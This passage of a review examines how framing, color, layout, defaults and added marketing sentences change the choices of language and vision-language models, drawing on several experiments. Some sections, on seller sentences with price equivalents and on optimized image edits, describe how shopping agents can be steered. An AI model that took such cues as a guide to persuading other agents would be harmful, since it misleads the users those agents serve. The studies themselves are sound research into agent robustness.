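The disease problem tests description invariance only if its two versions are equivalent, and Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that many readers don't take them that way. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, so a reader may understand it as "at least 200." The two sure programs are then no longer the same:

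| Sure program | Survivors if the number is exact | Survivors if it means "at least" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people will be saved | 200 | 200 to 600 |
| 400 people will die | 200 | 0 to 200 |

Someone who reads the numbers as minimums has a good reason to choose the sure program in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. When Mandel asked people how they understood the number in a similar problem, 64% said "at least" and 30% said "exactly." The framing effect appeared only among those who said "at least."

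If ambiguity fully explained the framing effect, adding the word "exactly" should remove it. In one of Mandel's experiments, 58% of people chose the sure program in the gain version and 26% in the loss version with the original wording. With "exactly," the shares were 59% and 43%, but the reduction in the gap was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version, compared with about 38 in Mandel's, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly."

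Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both outcomes of the sure option, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved." The original problem already does this for the gamble. Kühberger reports that completing the sure option makes the effect disappear, and Mandel found the same. But DeKay's experiment with 1,697 American adults found that framing effects persist even when both options are complete. He concludes that uneven ambiguity may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem to be necessary. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) also object, in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, that even logically equivalent frames can send different signals.

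Chandramouli and Gernand's descriptions of the safe options leave out the same information, and neither they nor Zhang and colleagues asked the models how they understood the numbers. The "worst case" card supplies the missing information for the loss version. In the outbreak problem, it says that at worst 400 people are not saved under the safe program, which rules out more than 400 deaths. If a model had read "400 people will die" as "at least 400," the card should have made the safe program more attractive to it. The models opened the card in most runs, and safe choices under loss wording became more common in most models, as the "at least" reading would predict. But that reading can't explain GPT-4o mini's behavior. With a limit of four cards, it opened the "worst case" card in 95% of its runs and still showed a 66-point gap between the gain and loss versions.

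## How do color and visual layout affect models that read images?

A vision-language model (VLM) can choose differently when only the shading in an image changes and the numbers stay the same. In a test of six models, one almost reversed its choice, three shifted by 5 to 10 percentage points, and two showed no detectable change. Several recent VLMs also favor products near the top of a picture far more strongly than people do.

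A VLM divides an image into patches and converts them into visual tokens, which it processes together with the prompt's tokens. A patch that contains a number usually also contains the color behind it. Changing the color may therefore change the model's choice either because the model favors certain colors, such as green, or because it misreads a number. Experiments with images thus need the same check for misreading as experiments with tables.

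### One payoff matrix in two color schemes

In April 2026, Ong showed six VLMs the two colored versions of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Each model chose 1,000 times with each image. Ong told the models in the prompt that no rounds had taken place yet, so each choice was a separate opening move.

| Model | Temperature | Cooperated, cooperation in green | Cooperated, cooperation in red | Shift in logits |
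|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 620 | 36 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 987 | 918 | 2.5 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.7 | 970 | 877 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.7 | 592 | 537 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.0 | 983 | 979 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 11B | 0.7 | 418 | 400 | 0.1 |

The last column estimates how much the colors changed the difference between the logits for cooperating and defecting. It is the change in the log-odds of cooperating, multiplied by the temperature. Multiplying by the temperature makes the models easier to compare, because Ong used higher temperatures for models that otherwise gave nearly the same answer every time. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini's logits would imply cooperation rates of about 71% and 0.2%, a wider gap than Ong observed.

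GPT-4o almost always cooperated, so its change of seven percentage points was a large relative increase in defections, from 13 to 82. Claude also almost always cooperated, and an effect was even harder to detect. Its shift in logits was about as large as Qwen's statistically significant shift, but 17 defections in one condition and 21 in the other are too few to distinguish an effect from chance. LLaMA's result is better evidence of robustness because its choices were fairly evenly split, which makes a shift easier to detect. The data rule out a drop in its cooperation of more than about six points.

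In the discussion, Ong puts the effect of visual priming at roughly 5 to 10%. That range fits the results for GPT-4o, Pixtral and Qwen, but not for Gemini, which shifted by 58 points.

The experiment used a single pair of images, so a thousand answers per image give a precise estimate for those two but don't show what would happen with a paler green or a different font. It also didn't include an uncolored matrix for comparison, so we can't tell whether the models favored green or avoided red. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested.

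LLaMA was also less robust than it appears in the table. With the payoffs in words and no image, it cooperated in 14% of 200 rounds, compared with 40% to 42% when given a colored matrix. Pixtral's cooperation rate rose from 63% without an image to between 88% and 97% with one. For both models, adding the matrix as an image changed cooperation more than varying its colors did.

Even an irrelevant picture can change a model's choice. Ong described the payoffs in words and attached one of 60 generated images, half of which showed kind or helpful people and half selfish or aggressive ones. Qwen's defection rate rose from 30% with kind images to 38% with selfish ones, Pixtral's from 63% to 73% and Claude's from 2% to 7%, while LLaMA's stayed at 79%. Claude responded to these pictures even though it showed no clear response to color. Pixtral defected in only 37% of rounds without a picture, so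 adding a kind image raised its defection rate more than switching from a kind image to a selfish one. Telling the models to ignore the image clearly helped only GPT-4o, and asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better for Qwen and Pixtral.

### Masking parts of the matrix

An engineer could remove the effect of color by hiding the tokens that carry it, if the model doesn't need those tokens to read the payoffs. Ong tried this with Pixtral, an open-weights model. To make the model rely on the image, Ong first removed all text that explained the payoffs. With no tokens hidden, Pixtral cooperated 996 times out of 1,000 when cooperation was shown in green and 919 times when it was shown in red.

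Ong hid 50% to 90% of the visual tokens, starting with those that seemed least useful. One method ranked tokens by attention, the weight the model gives each token when computing its answer, and the other by their similarity to the words of the instructions. At each masking level, Pixtral also answered eight questions about each image, such as how much player A loses if both players defect.

The color effect shrank once masking passed 70%, but it stayed statistically significant until 90%, when Pixtral could no longer extract the essential information. Its reading had already failed at 80%, where its written reasoning showed that it detected nothing in the image. Its remaining correct answers at that level, such as "0", a common payoff in prisoner's dilemmas, seem to have been guesses. Ong therefore found no level of masking that removed the influence of color while leaving the matrix readable.

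At 80%, the colors still affected Pixtral's choices even though it could not report the payoffs. A model's report of what it sees is therefore an incomplete guide to what influences it. Masking probably failed because the shading lies directly behind the numbers. A VLM's image encoder also mixes information between patches, so hiding one token may not remove all the information from that patch.

### Red figures and investors

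People respond to color in financial displays as well. *Visual Finance* (Bazley, Cronqvist and Mormann, 2021) reports eight experiments in which red figures changed people's attitudes to risk, their expectations of stock returns and their trades. An earlier version, *In the Red* (2017), found that people took fewer risks when potential losses appeared in red and expected lower returns after seeing past price falls in red.

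Red's effect on investors did not appear in colorblind people and was weaker in China, where red represents prosperity. Niccum (2021) reports in *The color red influences investor behavior, financial research reveals* that other colors did not produce the effect. The learned meaning of red therefore explains the result better than the color's ability to catch the eye. Ong's experiment has no comparable controls. A second pair of images in blue and orange would help show whether VLMs respond to the usual meanings of red and green or to any difference in shading.

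### Backgrounds, size and order on web pages

Web pages offer many more ways to make an option stand out. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues tested 48 of them in January 2026 on copies of real pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. They changed the appearance or position of the first item on each page but kept its content the same. The variants fall into eight families: background color, text color, font, font size, placement on the page, the size of the item's card, sharpness and order in the list.

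Four agents scrolled through screenshots of each page, looked for the best item and clicked on one. Three were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the fourth was OpenAI's computer-use agent, CUA. Each variant had 50 trials.

A colored background raised an item's share of clicks by an average of 11.7 percentage points across seven colors. Enlarging the card from 0.8 to 1.2 times its normal size raised clicks by 12%, and enlarging it from 0.8 to 1.5 times raised them by 20%. Blurring the whole card, including its text, cut CUA's click rate from 36% to between 2% and 6%, depending on the strength of the blur. Blurring only the photograph usually had a much smaller effect. Changes to fonts and text colors had no consistent effect.

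The significance tests in the paper's appendix support some of these conclusions better than others. P-values were below 0.05 for six of the seven backgrounds, three of the five text colors, the blurred cards and the move to the end of the list, but not for the two enlarged cards (0.12 and 0.08). Agents also differed in ways the averages don't show. GLM-4.1V clicked the item in 64% of trials when the item's text was in Merriweather, a serif font, compared with 28% originally. Some variants could not be applied to every site, so part of such a difference may come from comparing different sets of sites.

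Moving the item from first to last had a large effect on every agent. Yu and colleagues also had a language model check whether the agent named the item in its written reasoning.

| Agent | Clicked, original place | Clicked, last place | Named, original place | Named, last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 26% | 11% | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32% | 12% | 55% | 42% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 28% | 3% | 41% | 33% |
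| OpenAI CUA | 36% | 1% | 65% | 15% |

CUA rarely named the item once it was placed last, probably because it often chose something else before scrolling that far. Choosing that early is a rule for when to stop searching, like accepting the first proposal in a negotiation. GLM, however, named the item almost as often as before but hardly ever clicked on it, so failing to reach the item can't explain most of the drop.

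### Letters and positions in a picture

In many images, an item's position and label change together. Software that helps a VLM refer to parts of a picture often places a letter or number on each item. If the labels run in reading order, the top left item gets the first label. In November 2026, Kim, Baek and Lee separated position from label in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, using computer-generated pictures of store shelves.

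Each picture shows twelve products on four shelves. Over twelve arrangements, every product stands in every position once. The letters A to L run in reading order, in reverse or at random. Kim and colleagues then fit a formula in which each product's score is the sum of a letter effect α, a position effect γ and a product effect δ:

P(j) = exp(αⱼ + γⱼ + δⱼ) / Σₖ exp(αₖ + γₖ + δₖ)

This is the softmax formula with each score split into three parts. Varying the arrangements separates the effect of position from that of the product, and varying the letter orders separates the effect of position from that of the letter. The table shows how much a letter or position multiplies the odds that a model chooses a product. All three models answered without a reasoning step.

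| Chooser | Letter A instead of an average letter | Top shelf instead of bottom shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| People | – | 1.1 |

The figure for people comes from an earlier study in which 348 shoppers chose from photographs of shelves. The estimates for the models are less precise than they look in the table, and GPT-6 Luna's top-shelf effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of nearly five.

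The effects of shelf position and letter combine, so moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top and changing its label from an average letter to A would multiply its odds of being chosen by about 4.5 for Qwen, 11 for Claude and 17 for GPT-6 Luna. The letter effect is mainly due to A itself rather than to being the first label, because M gained far less when the labels ran from M to X. Buchanan and Foster found that letters had little effect in their text menus, but that result does not hold for these pictures.

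Kim and colleagues also turned the pictures upside down and kept the letters upright. Qwen and Claude then favored the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. When the researchers sent the four shelves as separate images in random order, both models favored the shelf in the first image. Their preference therefore seems to depend on what comes first in the input. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for the first image, and in real shelf photographs it favored products near the bottom. A correction for position bias that works on one type of image could therefore make the bias worse on another.

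The models' preferences among products were largely stable despite these position effects. After correcting for letters, positions and sampling noise, Kim and colleagues compared preferences in the standard pictures with those under reworded prompts and six other conditions, such as mirrored images, price tags and new letters. Of the 21 correlations for the three models, 17 were above 0.9. The correlations with preferences from a text list of the same products were only 0.56 to 0.60. A photograph of a package contains information that the product's name leaves out, so these lower correlations do not show that the models were inconsistent.

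A yellow frame around one product, the visual counterpart of a highlighted row in a text table, still multiplied that product's share of choices by 4.4 to 5.8.

### Screenshots and price

An option's position in an image can affect a model's choice so strongly that it hides other effects. Buecheler and colleagues put two product cards side by side in a screenshot to test whether a more attractive photograph could justify a higher price. At equal prices, the model chose the first product every time. Each photograph came first in half of the trials, so the model chose each one exactly half the time, and the experiment could not measure how much the better photograph was worth.

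The text version gave similar results when prices were equal, but not when one product cost more. With a 10% price difference, the model that saw screenshots still picked the first product 85% of the time. The more expensive product came first in half of the trials, so even if the model always picked the first product when it was cheaper, it must have picked the more expensive product in at least about 70% of the trials where that product came first. In the text version without added sentences, GPT-4o almost never picked the more expensive product at the same price difference. The comparison is rough because the more expensive product in the screenshots also had the better photograph, and the two results may come from different models.

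### Edited photographs

Sellers can also change the photograph itself. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) measured how much this helps in four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, booking a hotel and selecting a job candidate. It used 100 images per task and tested nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models compared two images at a time, in both orders, and the researchers excluded pairs in which the answer changed with the order. This protects the results from position bias, but it may also remove close comparisons and make the remaining preferences look stronger.

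The researchers asked an image generator to make each picture more appealing while keeping the same object. In pairwise comparisons, the edited images had a 0.2 to 0.4 higher probability of being chosen than the originals.

They then used three automated search methods to find better edits. In their own method, a panel of AI judges compares two edited versions of an image, seeing the pair in both orders. A language model uses the judges' reasons to rewrite the editing instructions for the loser, and an image generator follows the new instructions to produce several challengers. The best challenger faces the winner in the next round, and the process ends when neither version has a clear advantage. This method and one of the other two often raised the probability of a choice by a further 0.1 to 0.3.

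People responded to the edits too. In an online study with 154 participants, simple edits raised an option's probability of being chosen by 0.26 to 0.32, which is within the range for the models. The automated search added at most 0.13 for people. Its judges were copies of Gemini 3 Flash, so the later edits may have suited models better than people.

Many of these edits changed more than presentation. A twilight photograph shows the same house, but the search also added landscaping to houses, better furniture to hotel rooms and business clothes to job candidates. A guest has good reason to prefer a room with better furniture. If the furniture exists only in the edited picture, the model has relied on false evidence, which is a different problem from favoring an irrelevant color. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that presentation and substance are hard to separate in some of their images.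 The 0.2 to 0.4 figure is therefore a good estimate of what a seller could gain by editing a photograph, but it doesn't reliably show how far VLMs violate description invariance.

As a defense, the researchers had an image model even out irrelevant features, such as lighting, in both pictures before the VLM chose. Three rounds of this worked better than one but did not remove the advantage of the optimized images. The defense also made more choices depend on the order of the pictures, as expected when two options become harder to tell apart.

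### Did the models misread the images?

Kim and colleagues tested reading most directly, by asking each model for the letter on a named product or on the product with a certain price. The three larger models were right 93% to 94% of the time for names and 99% to 100% for prices. They read the bottom shelf about as well as the top, so misreading does not explain their preference for products on the top shelf. Two small open models, with fewer than a billion parameters each, found the named product only 25% and 58% of the time, so their choices reveal much less about what they prefer.

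The larger models also did well when the prompt described a specific need, choosing the right product on 90% to 96% of shelves. For example, a model asked for something to check for a fever should choose the thermometer wherever it is on the shelf. As with portfolios, letters and positions mattered most when no option was clearly better.

A model can read prices without using them to choose, so a test of its choices can't replace a test of its reading. Without a budget in the prompt, price had no detectable effect on what the three models chose. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1% higher price reduced a product's share of choices by about 2.3% for Qwen, 2.7% for Claude and 5.6% for GPT-6 Luna, which shows that they could read the prices.

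The other studies offer weaker checks. The model in Buecheler and colleagues' experiment picked the first product less often when prices differed, so it must have read at least some of the prices. Yu and colleagues recorded which items the agents named, which helps identify items they overlooked. CUA named the item in 65% of trials originally but in only 6% to 36% when the whole card was blurred, so its lower click rate on blurred cards is at least partly a reading failure. But the record is incomplete, since GLM clicked the item in 77% of trials with a green background and named it in only 40%.

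Cherep and colleagues checked that their edits preserved the identity of the object or scene, but this check doesn't measure how well the VLMs read the images. Ong's eight questions do test reading, but only in Pixtral. Gemini showed by far the largest color effect, and without the same questions we can't tell whether it favored the green cell or misread the numbers in the red one.

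## Do defaults, highlights and suggestions steer agents more than people?

In one game played by both people and models, several older and smaller models followed defaults and suggestions far more often than people did. The strongest reasoning models of 2025 followed them about as often as people. Broader claims that agents are more suggestible than people call for caution, because researchers disagree about how much nudges affect people and because many of the cues in these experiments contain useful information.

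The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized nudges in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning or taxing junk food is not, because a ban removes an option and a tax changes the price.

### How strongly do nudges affect people?

Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, averaged the results of published nudge experiments and found an effect of d = 0.43, or 43% of a standard deviation. A nudge of that strength would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about two-thirds. But they also detected moderate publication bias, which inflates the average because experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't.

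Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias severe. After correcting for it, they estimated an effect of 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. An effect of 0.04 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to less than 52%. The corrected data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one, so they don't show that nudges never work. The evidence against an effect was strong for nudges that only provide information, but inconclusive for those that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

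An average also doesn't show how much nudges differ. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, point out that even if the average effect is only 0.08, 95% of the individual effects could lie anywhere within 1.00 of it. They name defaults as one of the few nudges that can be expected to work well. The research methods blog Data Colada used the same 447 effects as a typical example of problems with meta-analysis.

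Trials outside universities avoid much of the publication bias. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full records of two "nudge units", which run such trials for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* recounts that the 126 trials covered 23 million people and that the nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. A ten-point shift in a language model would be close to the journal average but about seven times the nudge units' average, so a fair comparison has to give people and models the same task.

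### A game with hidden prizes

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared how nudges affect eight models and people. The version published in June 2026, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, covers fourteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The game and the human data come from a 2023 study by Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths.

The player sees a table in which each row is a prize with a point value and each column is a basket. The cells show how many of each prize a basket holds, from 0 to 10, but they start hidden. The player can reveal cells one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. The payoff is the total value of the prizes in that basket minus the points spent on reveals.

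In one game, baskets contain prizes A to E, worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points each. A good player reveals a few cells in row D, because D prizes add the most to a basket's value, and ignores row A, because A prizes add little. Picking baskets at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184. Revealing all 25 cells would deduct 50 points, more than the gain of about 34 points from playing well.

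**Defaults.** In half of the default games, the player could accept a preselected basket at the start or decline it and play as usual. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. People chose that basket 51% of the time when there was no default and 88% of the time when it was the default. Most models also chose it about 51% of the time without a default. When it was the default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini chose it 99% of the time. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not differ significantly from people.

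Accepting every default was a good strategy. In the 2025 data, the four models that did so earned about 180 points each, compared with 175 for people. GPT-4o mini gained the most. Without a default it earned 143 points, less than random play, because it spent too many points revealing cells. But the default is less dependable when one prize is worth far more than the others, so a careful player would decline it more often in those games. People did not do this either, since they accepted good and bad defaults at about the same rate.

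**Suggestions.** In other games, a message recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its highest prize count for free. One message read "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" in a game where A was worth 19 points and B was worth 11. If the basket also holds four Bs, it is worth 8 × 19 + 4 × 11 = 196 points, well above the average of 150, so taking this suggestion is reasonable. If A were worth only 1 point, the eight A prizes would be a poor reason to choose the basket.

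People accepted 35% of the suggestions that came at the start. In the 2025 version of the experiment, the eight models accepted between 62% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 99% (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-4o earned 171 points without suggestions but fewer than 160 with them, so it lost more than half of its advantage over random play. The suggestions hardly changed people's earnings.

When the suggestion came after the player had picked a basket, people switched to it 25% of the time. Many models switched 42% to 77% of the time, while o3-mini switched only 7% of the time. A player who has already searched usually holds a better basket, so it makes sense to accept late suggestions less often than early ones. Cherep and colleagues nevertheless treat any difference in how players respond to early and late suggestions as arbitrary, because the timing doesn't change what the suggested basket is worth.

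**Highlights.** The third type of cue reduced the points needed to reveal a cell in one randomly chosen row from 3 to 1. When that row held the most valuable prize, people made their first reveal there 94% of the time. When it didn't, they did so 57% of the time, compared with 83% to 100% for eight of the models, including GPT-4o (83%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (86%) and GPT-5 Mini (95%). Cherep and colleagues call these reveals suboptimal, but that label is too broad. If the prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points, spending 1 point to reveal a cell in the 13-point row may be better than spending 3 points to reveal one in the 16-point row. Only starting with the row whose prize is worth 1 point is clearly wasteful.

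Responding to the display can also be a sign of skill. When the experimenters revealed six cells in advance, people earned 163 points if the cells were chosen at random and 175 if they were the most useful ones. GPT-5's earnings rose from 172 to 180, while GPT-4o mini earned between 130 and 138 whichever cells were revealed.

### Instructions, examples and reasoning

Asking the models to think step by step did little to reduce their sensitivity to the cues. Showing them twelve games played by people made some of them search more like people but didn't remove the sensitivity. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every default at the start unless it had seen these examples, but even without them it usually chose the default basket later in the game.

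More reasoning had a clearer effect. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took 99% of the defaults and 64% of the early suggestions. At the medium setting, it took defaults less often than people did, and it no longer took early suggestions significantly more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, started in the wrong highlighted row more often when it reasoned more. In the default games, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at the low setting as at the minimal one, and more than 100 times as much at the medium setting. Accepting every default gave a good payoff, so a model that took fewer defaults had not necessarily improved.

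### Messages on real shopping pages

In September 2025, Cherep and colleagues tested shopping agents with ABxLab, a framework that edits each web page before the agent reads it. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The researchers combined 50 pairs of products with ten messages and showed each message on the first product, the second or neither. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials.

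In the original pairs, ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and prices by at most 50%. The researchers then chose new pairs with equal ratings, and finally edited the pages so prices matched too. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Message | Message, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
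| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | 31 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | – |

The figures above 50 probably include comparisons with trials in which the rival product had the message, because a product with an even chance can gain at most 50 points.

The messages had much more influence when ratings and prices were equal. Like position, a message can determine a close choice and hardly affect an easy one, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the models became more suggestible.

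The human figures come from 30 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform, who each made 50 choices from the original pairs. Only the messages had a statistically significant effect on their choices. People did not see the matched pairs, so the 10-point effect on them should be compared with GPT-4o's 31 points on the original pairs rather than its 62 points on the matched pairs. On the original pairs, the messages had a larger effect on eight of the 17 models than on people and a smaller effect on the other nine.

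Cherep and colleagues nonetheless conclude that agents' biases exceed people's on every dimension. This holds for their combined measure, the average effect of rating, price, order and message, which is about 7 points for people and 13 to 31 for the models. But a shopper who prefers a cheaper or better-rated product isn't necessarily biased. A small message effect doesn't always show good judgment either. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored the messages largely because it nearly always took the first product.

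A sentence about the user in the instructions could determine whether the messages had much effect. The messages had almost no influence on the six models in this part of the study when the instructions said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. If the user was instead described as valuing such recommendations highly, the models followed the messages almost every time and paid little attention to price and rating.

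### What is a sentence worth in money?

Once a model picks the listing with a cue every time, the share of choices can't show how strong the cue is. Buecheler and colleagues therefore used their matched products to measure each cue's price equivalent, which is the premium at which the model picks the listing with the added sentence half the time. For example, if the model picks it 55% of the time at a premium of 12% and 20% of the time at 18%, linear interpolation puts the price equivalent at about 12.9%.

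The table shows results for GPT-4o with six pairs of headphones. In the last two rows, each listing states the same fact in a different form.

| Sentence on the more expensive product | Chosen at equal prices | Price equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
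| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (other listing: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |
| "Rated 4.8 out of 5 by buyers." (other listing: "Rated 9.6 out of 10 by buyers.") | – | 0.0% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the serial number almost as reliably as the one with the best-seller sentence. But it stopped choosing the serial-number product at a premium of about 2%, while it kept choosing the best seller until the premium reached about 13%. On $130 headphones, a 12.9% premium is about $17, so a seller could add the best-seller sentence, charge $140 and still win most of the sales against a matching product at $130.

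These figures are approximate, and they varied with the product and the wording of the instructions. Across the six pairs of headphones, estimates for the best-seller sentence ranged from 10% to more than 26%. For the pair that actually cost $130, the estimate was 10%, or $13. In a smaller repeat with the original instructions, the best-seller sentence was worth 12.0% and the gain–loss wording 17.2%. Across four versions of the instructions, the best-seller sentence ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% and the gain–loss wording from 14.0% to 19.3%. In one version, the best-seller sentence was worth more than the gain–loss wording.

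The price equivalent of a cue, like that of position, depends partly on how strongly the model responds to price, and that response varied with the cue. Without any added sentence, each extra percentage point on the price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1. The drop was about 0.3 with the best-seller sentence and about 0.1 with the gain–loss wording. This weaker response to price helps explain how the gain–loss wording could offset a 22% premium even though GPT-4o chose the product with that wording only 72% of the time at equal prices.

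The cues affected other models differently. The best-seller sentence was worth 13.4% to Llama 3.3 70B, 10.4% to GPT-4o mini and 1.8% to Claude Sonnet. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet chose the nearly sold-out product only 19% of the time, so scarcity made it less likely to choose a product. Nova Micro, which hardly responds to price, kept choosing the best seller at more than double the price.

### Does the cue add information?

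Most of the cues in these experiments do more than change the presentation. Ratings and prices describe the product, so the largest effects in the ABxLab table are not effects of presentation. The most effective message there said that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had named the product a top pick, which would be good evidence if true. The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which changes the offer. In the basket game, the default tended to be a good basket, the suggestion revealed a cell, and the highlight lowered a cost.

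GPT-4o also distinguished between relevant and irrelevant advice. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%, while "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 1.9%. Sentence length wasn't the main cause, because the best-seller claim was still worth 10.6% when the other listing carried a neutral sentence of similar length. This suggests that GPT-4o treated the claims as evidence about the product. It may have given them too much weight, since any seller can write such a sentence and the experiment gave the model no way to check it.

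The gain–loss pair is the clearest case of a cue that adds no information, because both listings report that nine out of ten buyers keep the product. The wording was worth 22.3% for GPT-4o, 9.3% for Claude Haiku, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and 1.6% for GPT-4o mini, but nothing for Llama 3.3 70B. Restating a rating on another scale, or 25% as "1 in 4", had no effect on GPT-4o. Wording alone can therefore have an effect, but the effect depends on the model, and the evidence for it comes from a single pair of sentences. Buecheler and colleagues did not give the task to people, so their results can't show whether the models were more sensitive to this wording than human shoppers.

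The basket game could provide a cleaner comparison if the experimenters picked the default at random and told the players so. The default would then carry no information about the prizes, so a player who always accepted it would average 150 points, the same as one who picked baskets at random.

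## Why does presentation change choices, and does reasoning prevent it?

A model that picks the first of two identical products may favor the first position regardless of which product is listed there. It may be copying choices that people make in its training text. It may have misread the payoffs, or it may have no firm preference, so any small influence can decide its choice. These causes can combine, and reasoning should help with some more than others.

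### A pull toward certain positions

Part of position bias may come from the causal mask used in most language models, which lets each token draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose that a text has three tokens and that each gives equal weight to everything it can draw on. After one layer, the last token takes a third of its information from each of the three. But the second and third tokens now contain information from earlier tokens, so after two layers the last token takes 61% of its information from the first token, 28% from the second and only 11% from itself.

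*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes proofs that this kind of structure biases deeper layers toward earlier positions. It also warns that such weights show how information moves through a model, not how much a token influences the answer.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models searched for a correct answer among as many as 160 candidates. As expected, their picks moved toward the front as the list grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. This also happened when the experimenters numbered the list in reverse, so a preference for low numbers can't explain it.

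Training may also play a part, since the causal mask doesn't explain why some models favor later positions, as GPT-4o did in Herr and colleagues' games. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores possible answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested, with differences of 2% to 28% between answer positions. One of them, DeBERTa, has no causal mask and strongly favored the last answer. A chat model could pick up such a bias as it learns to give answers that score higher, but this is still a hypothesis.

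Position bias can also vary with the difficulty of the choice. Buchanan and Foster sorted their menus by difficulty and compared the bonus for the first slot in the easiest, middle and hardest thirds. In Llama 3.1 70B, the bonus averaged 0.56 logits and varied by only 0.07 between the groups. In Gemma 2, it averaged 0.79 logits and varied by 0.90, so the average describes that model's bias poorly.

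A model's preference for particular answer words is separate from its preference for a position. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured both in Gemma 4, along with the effect of the sources' wording, on one scale. The model had almost no preference for one answer word over another (0.003) and a modest position effect (0.27). The wording of the sources affected it about four times as much as position did (1.05). GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, favored the letter B far more than either position.

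### Copying people

People also accept defaults and prefer sure gains, so a model could have learned to do the same from text about people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, to test how readily models copy people. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B that the currencies were equal in value but that people treat them differently, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The researchers swapped the currencies' roles in half of the runs.

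Since the currencies have equal value, this lottery always pays the equivalent of 10. When the sure amount was also 10, in 37.5% of runs the models took it in the popular currency but not in the other one. When the sure amount was 5, taking it meant giving up half the money, but the models still followed the popular preference in 17% of runs. The models therefore copied less when copying cost more. Some copying may have been sensible when it cost nothing, because a popular currency might have an advantage that the prompt didn't mention.

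A second experiment reversed the amounts, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make the same choices, so they are not evidence that people generally prefer Tenits. The models favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a general preference for them in every run. Yechiam and Tarabeih regard this as illogical. But the prompt again included a statement that people treat the currencies differently, with these choices as examples, which encourages the inference.

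Two further experiments measured loss aversion with a coefficient λ, the weight on a loss relative to an equal gain. The models read about an invented experiment and then accepted or rejected coin tosses that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Qwen's λ averaged 1.74 after it read that people avoided losses and about 0.94 after it read that they sought gains. GPT-4o's λ changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The number of participants in the invented experiment, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference, although the smaller experiment is much weaker evidence.

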